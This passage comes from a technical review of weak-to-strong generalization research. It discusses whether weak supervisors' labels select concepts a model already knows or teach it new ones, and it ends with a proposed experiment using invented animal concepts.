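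This pattern favours selection, but the copying rate needs a baseline. A student trained on gold labels will also miss some of the hard questions that the supervisor misses. If the gold-trained student shares 30% of the supervisor's errors and the weakly trained student shares 45%, only 15 of those 45 percentage points are due to the weak labels.

### Simulated error patterns

To control the errors, Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a mid-sized model's activations for science questions. The supervisors used some of the activations and the students used all of them, so a student could always copy its supervisor exactly. These students improved very little on their supervisors. When the researchers instead trained students on gold labels, randomly flipped to match the supervisors' accuracy, the students became much more accurate than the labels. In a third version, they added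 random flips to one supervisor's labels, and the student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, removing the random errors but keeping the systematic ones.

The students had the same activations in all three versions, so the difference in their results came from the pattern of errors. Removing random errors takes only averaging, which a student learning from evidence can also do. Beating labels with independent errors therefore doesn't indicate selection.

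Language models were fine-tuned on sets of labels that had equal error rates but were wrong on different inputs. The sets included one that was wrong on the longest inputs, one that was wrong on the shortest, one that was wrong where a gold-trained model was least confident, and one that was wrong where that model was most confidently right. Results varied widely across the sets, and the fine-tuned models learned the errors on long inputs much faster than they learned a weak model's errors.

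In the most extreme version, every prompt ended with a remark giving the supervisor's verdict. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence objective. The students' knowledge of the tasks had not changed, but training seems to have selected the wrong concept, "repeat the verdict in the prompt", which was now easy to learn and fitted every label. Burns and colleagues worry that "what a human would say" will be similarly easy for future models to learn. If so, their main experiments understate how much of a problem imitation will be.

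### Changing the prior and reading out the concept

A more direct test is to keep the labels fixed and change the prior. Donoway and colleagues did this when measuring bits, by teaching models a prerequisite skill. In the nearest equivalent for weak-to-strong training, Burns and colleagues trained the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, without the human preferences between replies, before training it on reward modelling. This extra step raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the gold-trained student used for comparison also had it.

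The preference labels supplied none of that increase, which fits the idea that the extra text made the concept more salient. However, humans or stronger models wrote some of the replies, so the text may have contained information about what a good reply looks like.

Yao and colleagues changed the prior by starting from different pretraining snapshots. A linear probe's accuracy on a snapshot predicted how well that snapshot would do with weak labels, and was a better predictor than pretraining loss. For one model family and a harmlessness task, probe accuracy explained about 90% of the variation in performance with weak labels. Some of this relationship is expected from the setup, because their students were also linear classifiers on frozen activations.

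Burns and colleagues used linear probes to see what weak labels do inside the student. These are the average accuracies on a subset of the language tasks:

| Training of the model | Final classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | Linear probe trained on gold labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuned on weak labels | Linear probe trained on gold labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuned on gold labels | The model's own answers | 82% |

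Fine-tuning the student on weak labels closed 60% of the gap between the probe on the pretrained model and full fine-tuning on gold labels. The probe on the fine-tuned student reached 78%, noticeably better than the student's own answers. The student's activations therefore represented the true concept more accurately than its answers did. It had copied some of the supervisor's errors but kept the information needed to correct them.

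This is some of the best evidence for selection in weak-to-strong training, but the experiment lacks a control. The weak labels were mostly right, so they could have taught the student something about the task. Training on the text alone might also have made the concept easier for the probe to read out. Fine-tuning on shuffled labels before fitting the same probe would help distinguish these possibilities.

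### Human supervision in the pretraining data

Burns and colleagues warn of pretraining leakage, in which pretraining text already contains human answers to many of the tasks. They think GPT-4's pretraining data very likely included science questions similar to those in their tests. Weak labels could then select a concept the model had already learned from human answers. Pretraining text can't contain human answers to questions beyond human ability, so a superhuman model's knowledge may be harder to bring out.

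They suspect that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning. On many tasks, prompting their largest models with five gold examples worked about as well as fine-tuning.

A student can beat its supervisor without leakage, since the students in their image experiment did so after pretraining without class labels. But the labels in that experiment had to supply far more information than labels in a yes-or-no task. Even if the student had already sorted the pictures perfectly into 1,000 groups, matching the groups to their names would take about 8,500 bits.

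### Theories of latent concepts

Some researchers assume selection and derive its consequences. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) treat a strong model as a mixture of concepts. The model draws a concept at random, with some more likely than others, and answers using it. Each concept is a linear rule plus noise, and the user wants the model to use a particular one. The supervisor uses that concept, but with extra random noise or a distorted version of the rule.

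Fine-tuning on a distorted supervisor's labels cannot find the right rule in this model. The trained student is a blend of the supervisor's rule and its own starting mixture, and its average squared error is at least

(W + η²S)/(1 + η)²

where W is the supervisor's squared error, S is the student's before training, and η is how strongly training holds the student to its starting point. If W is 0.4 and S is 0.8, the bound is lowest at η = 0.5, where it is 0.27. The student can beat its supervisor, but more labels will not take it below 0.27.

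Putting the weak examples in the student's prompt works better. The student infers which concept the examples illustrate and answers new questions using its own undistorted version of that concept. Researchers can then fine-tune the student on those answers, a method called label refinement. The probability the student assigns to wrong concepts shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. When the supervisor's rule is distorted, halving its overlap with the correct rule quadruples the number of examples needed.

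The theory relies on the generous assumption that the supervisor's rule doesn't overlap with any of the student's other concepts, so the rule's mistakes never make a wrong concept look right.

To test the theory, the researchers had weak models answer questions in the style of a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in a certain film, one gave the wrong actor in good pirate style. The style is what the labels should convey, and the factual errors are what the student should ignore. GPT-4o scored each answer out of 10 for content and style. With Llama 2 7B as supervisor and GPT-4o-mini as student, three methods gave these results on questions from TruthfulQA:

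| Training answers | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own, after seeing weak examples in its prompt | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| From an intermediate model trained on the weak answers | 3.79 | 8.42 |
| A weak answer and one of the student's own for each question | 7.92 | 2.38 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the weak answers also taught the style and lowered the content scores, and worse supervisors lowered them more. The same weak answers could therefore work mainly as selection in a prompt and do something closer to teaching in fine-tuning. But the lower content scores needn't mean that the student had learned false facts. For example, when asked for rhymes, one fine-tuned student only said in pirate style that it would help with rhymes.

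Somerstep and colleagues also argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student beats the same model without weak labels, meaning the labels' marginal contribution must be positive. On two sets of maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed this test after ordinary fine-tuning on weak answers but passed it after label refinement.

In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) found that in a more general version of the model, neither fine-tuning on weak labels nor label refinement reaches the right answer, even with unlimited data. Refinement stays biased because a prompt with a fixed number of examples always leaves some probability on the wrong concepts. This is compatible with the 2024 result, in which the bias shrinks as the prompt gets longer.

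A method that identifies the concept explicitly reaches the right answer. It estimates the separate concepts from the strong model's outputs, estimates how common each one is from the weak labels, and then matches the two sets. This works only if the concepts are statistically distinguishable and each distorted concept resembles its own original more than any other original.

In a persona experiment, Somerstep and colleagues sorted the strong model's answers into clusters, found the cluster closest to the weak labels, and fine-tuned the strong model on that cluster alone. The model learned the persona and kept its accuracy. This is pure selection, because the weak labels only determine which cluster is used and the strong model never trains on them. The researchers describe the procedure as idealised and doubt that it would be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. The experiment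 can't show that selection is what normally happens, because they assumed that the strong model already had the desired persona.

### Finding a direction within a known family

Labels have a larger role in Awano and Suzuki's theory of May 2026, because they determine which direction is selected from the family that pretraining leaves open. In the simulation, this requires determining 127 numbers, compared with 1,023 without pretraining.

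The theory assumes that nearly all training inputs come from that family and that the supervisor's direction is already almost right. It also requires a special transformation of the weak labels and a reward that is the same for a feature value and its negative.

The theory guarantees only that the student gets to within the supervisor's own error of the right direction, so it does not explain how a student becomes more accurate than its supervisor on the task. In the theory, the student surpasses the supervisor by learning the task while keeping its other abilities, which the supervisor never had.

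In the simulation, many of the neurons for the task ended up about 95% aligned with the right direction, while neurons for another task hardly moved. With ordinary fine-tuning on gold labels, the other task's neurons moved towards the new task. But the gold-label run also used different inputs and untransformed labels, so the comparison doesn't show that weak labels preserve abilities better than gold ones.

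### When the mix of inputs changes

The mix of training inputs can also affect whether the student beats its supervisor. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies tasks where an irrelevant feature usually goes with the right answer. For example, most photos of cows might show pasture and most photos of camels might show desert. The minority group contains the exceptions, such as a cow in a desert.

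In their mathematical model, both student and supervisor have features that can express the right answer exactly, and both learn linear weights on those features. The student represents the background more simply, so it has fewer weights to estimate. If the two models represent the background in completely different ways and weak labels are plentiful, their errors are proportional to

supervisor: p + (t − a)²m

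student: 1 + (u − a)²m

Here a is the minority share in the supervisor's gold training data, u is the minority share in the inputs the supervisor labels for the student, and t is the minority share in the test data. The number p is one plus the number of background features the supervisor uses, and m measures how different the groups are.

Suppose p = 3, m = 30, a = 40% and t = 50%. The supervisor's error is 3.3. If the student's inputs also have a 40% minority share, the student's error is 1. If the minority share is 10%, the student's error is 3.7, which is worse than the supervisor's however many weak labels the student gets.

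Experiments on four image datasets gave a similar pattern. When supervisors had trained on very unbalanced data, students beat them by more if the students' inputs were equally unbalanced than if they were more balanced. The supervisor's test accuracy doesn't depend on the student's inputs, so the more balanced inputs must have made the students less accurate. A likely reason is that the supervisor makes most of its systematic errors on the minority group, so a balanced set contains more of these errors. Retraining students on the examples they were most confident about, with a loss more tolerant of wrong labels, improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

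In Liu and colleagues' theory, the student gains because it has fewer weights to estimate and so picks up less of the supervisor's error. The student does not choose between ready-made concepts. An experiment that compares selection with evidence therefore needs the same mix of inputs in every arm.

### A proposed experiment

The following design is a proposal, and its numbers are either invented or calculated from simple assumptions.

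The inputs are sentences about 80 animals. Sixty appear equally often in training, and the other 20 appear only in the test. The student answers yes or no to a question that isn't in the prompt.

The salient concept is "mammal", which covers half the animals. The arbitrary concept is "veth", a made-up word. After pretraining, the researcher flips a coin for each animal to decide whether it is a veth.

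One copy of the student has an altered prior because, before it receives any labels, it trains on an invented field guide that lists which animals are veths. All the other copies train on a guide of the same length based on different coin flips, so the extra training can't explain any difference.

There are four types of labels:

- gold labels
- labels with independent errors, each wrong with a probability of 20%
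- labels with systematic errors, always wrong about the same 12 of the 60 animals
- shuffled labels, which serve as a label-free baseline

The researcher trains students on 12 labels (one for each of 12 animals), 60 (one per animal), 300 (five per animal) and 660 (eleven per animal). Three conditions (mammals, veths, and veths after the right guide), four types of labels, four label counts and five random seeds make 240 training runs. The remaining two baselines are prompts without labels. One leaves the question unstated, and the other names the concept, as in "Is this animal a veth?"

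Three imaginary students learn from the labels in different ways. The first only selects, so it only has to work out whether "yes" means mammal or not mammal. The second knows nothing about animals and takes a majority vote of the labels for each one. The third selects like the first but can also learn exceptions. For each animal, it favours the familiar concept by 10,000 to 1, and it assumes that 20% of labels are wrong at random.

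| Student and labels | 12 labels | 60 | 300 | 660 | New animals, after 660 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only selects, familiar concept, either type of error | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only selects, veths without the right guide | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Votes on each animal, independent errors | 56% | 80% | 94% | 99% | 50% |
| Votes on each animal, systematic errors | 56% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
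| Selects and learns exceptions, familiar concept, systematic errors | 99% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |

The familiar concept is "mammal", or "veth" for the copy with the right guide. In the last row, each wrong label about an animal shifts the odds by a factor of 4. Five wrong labels multiply the odds by 1,024, which isn't enough to overcome odds of 10,000 to 1. Eleven multiply them by about 4 million, which is enough.

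After 660 labels with systematic errors, the second and third students both score 80% on the animals they trained on. On new animals, the second student has to guess, but the third gets every one right because it still has the concept and has only memorised 12 exceptions.

Another test is to name the concept in the prompt. If the prompt leaves out the question, the baseline is 50%, and 60 labels with independent errors add 50 points for a student that selects "mammal" as the concept. With the question "Is this animal a mammal?" in the prompt, the baseline rises to nearly 100% and the labels add almost nothing. For veths, no wording of the prompt would raise the baseline without the right guide.

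Altering the prior is the strongest test, because the concept and labels stay the same. Suppose ordinary copies need 300 labels with independent errors to reach 94% on veths, and the copy with the right guide needs 20. Without the guide, even an ideal method would need about 145 such labels to reach 94% on 60 animals classified by coin flip. A student that needs only 20 must be using the guide, and the labels mostly serve to identify "veth" as the wanted concept.

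### Results that would stay ambiguous

If a supervisor's errors are independent, a student that beats it could be explained by either selection or evidence. Even when the student could copy its supervisor's mistakes exactly, a gain need not come from pretraining, as Zeinalpour and Najafi show with linear students. Training a copy of the student from random starting parameters would show how much of the gain arises without pretraining.

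A decline in accuracy as labels accumulate would also be ambiguous, because it could come from learned exceptions or from training for too long. If accuracy falls only on the 12 mislabelled animals, learned exceptions are the more likely cause.

If a student copied the supervisor's mistakes on new animals, a further experiment would be needed to explain why. Suppose the supervisor confused mammals with land animals, and so mislabeled six sea mammals and six land reptiles. A student that then mislabels new sea mammals has adopted a general rule. It may have selected "land animal" as a familiar concept or worked out the rule from the labels. To help tell which, an experimenter could repeat the test with errors that follow a second set of coin flips, and let only some copies read a guide describing those flips.

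The field guide might also make no difference. If the student can't answer "Is this animal a veth?" after reading it, the attempt to change the prior failed, and we can't conclude anything about labels from the result. If the student can answer but still needs 300 labels, it has the concept, but the concept isn't salient enough for fine-tuning to find it quickly.

When a copy doesn't have the right guide, systematic errors on veths can't separate the selection account from the evidence account. Nothing in the labels shows which animals are mislabelled, so no method can be expected to beat 80% once every animal has a label. This condition can still be used to check for leaks, because a student that consistently scores higher must have got information about the coin flips from somewhere else.

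Animals are also an easy case because a language model's concept of "mammal" is probably clear for almost every animal. Its concept of "safe code" may be clear for ordinary programs but vague for the ones nobody can check. Labels on ordinary programs could then select the concept without determining which of the uncheckable programs are safe. The researcher could imitate this by leaving the 20 test animals out of the field guide. The student might then quickly learn which animals in the guide are veths but still have to guess about the 20 left out.
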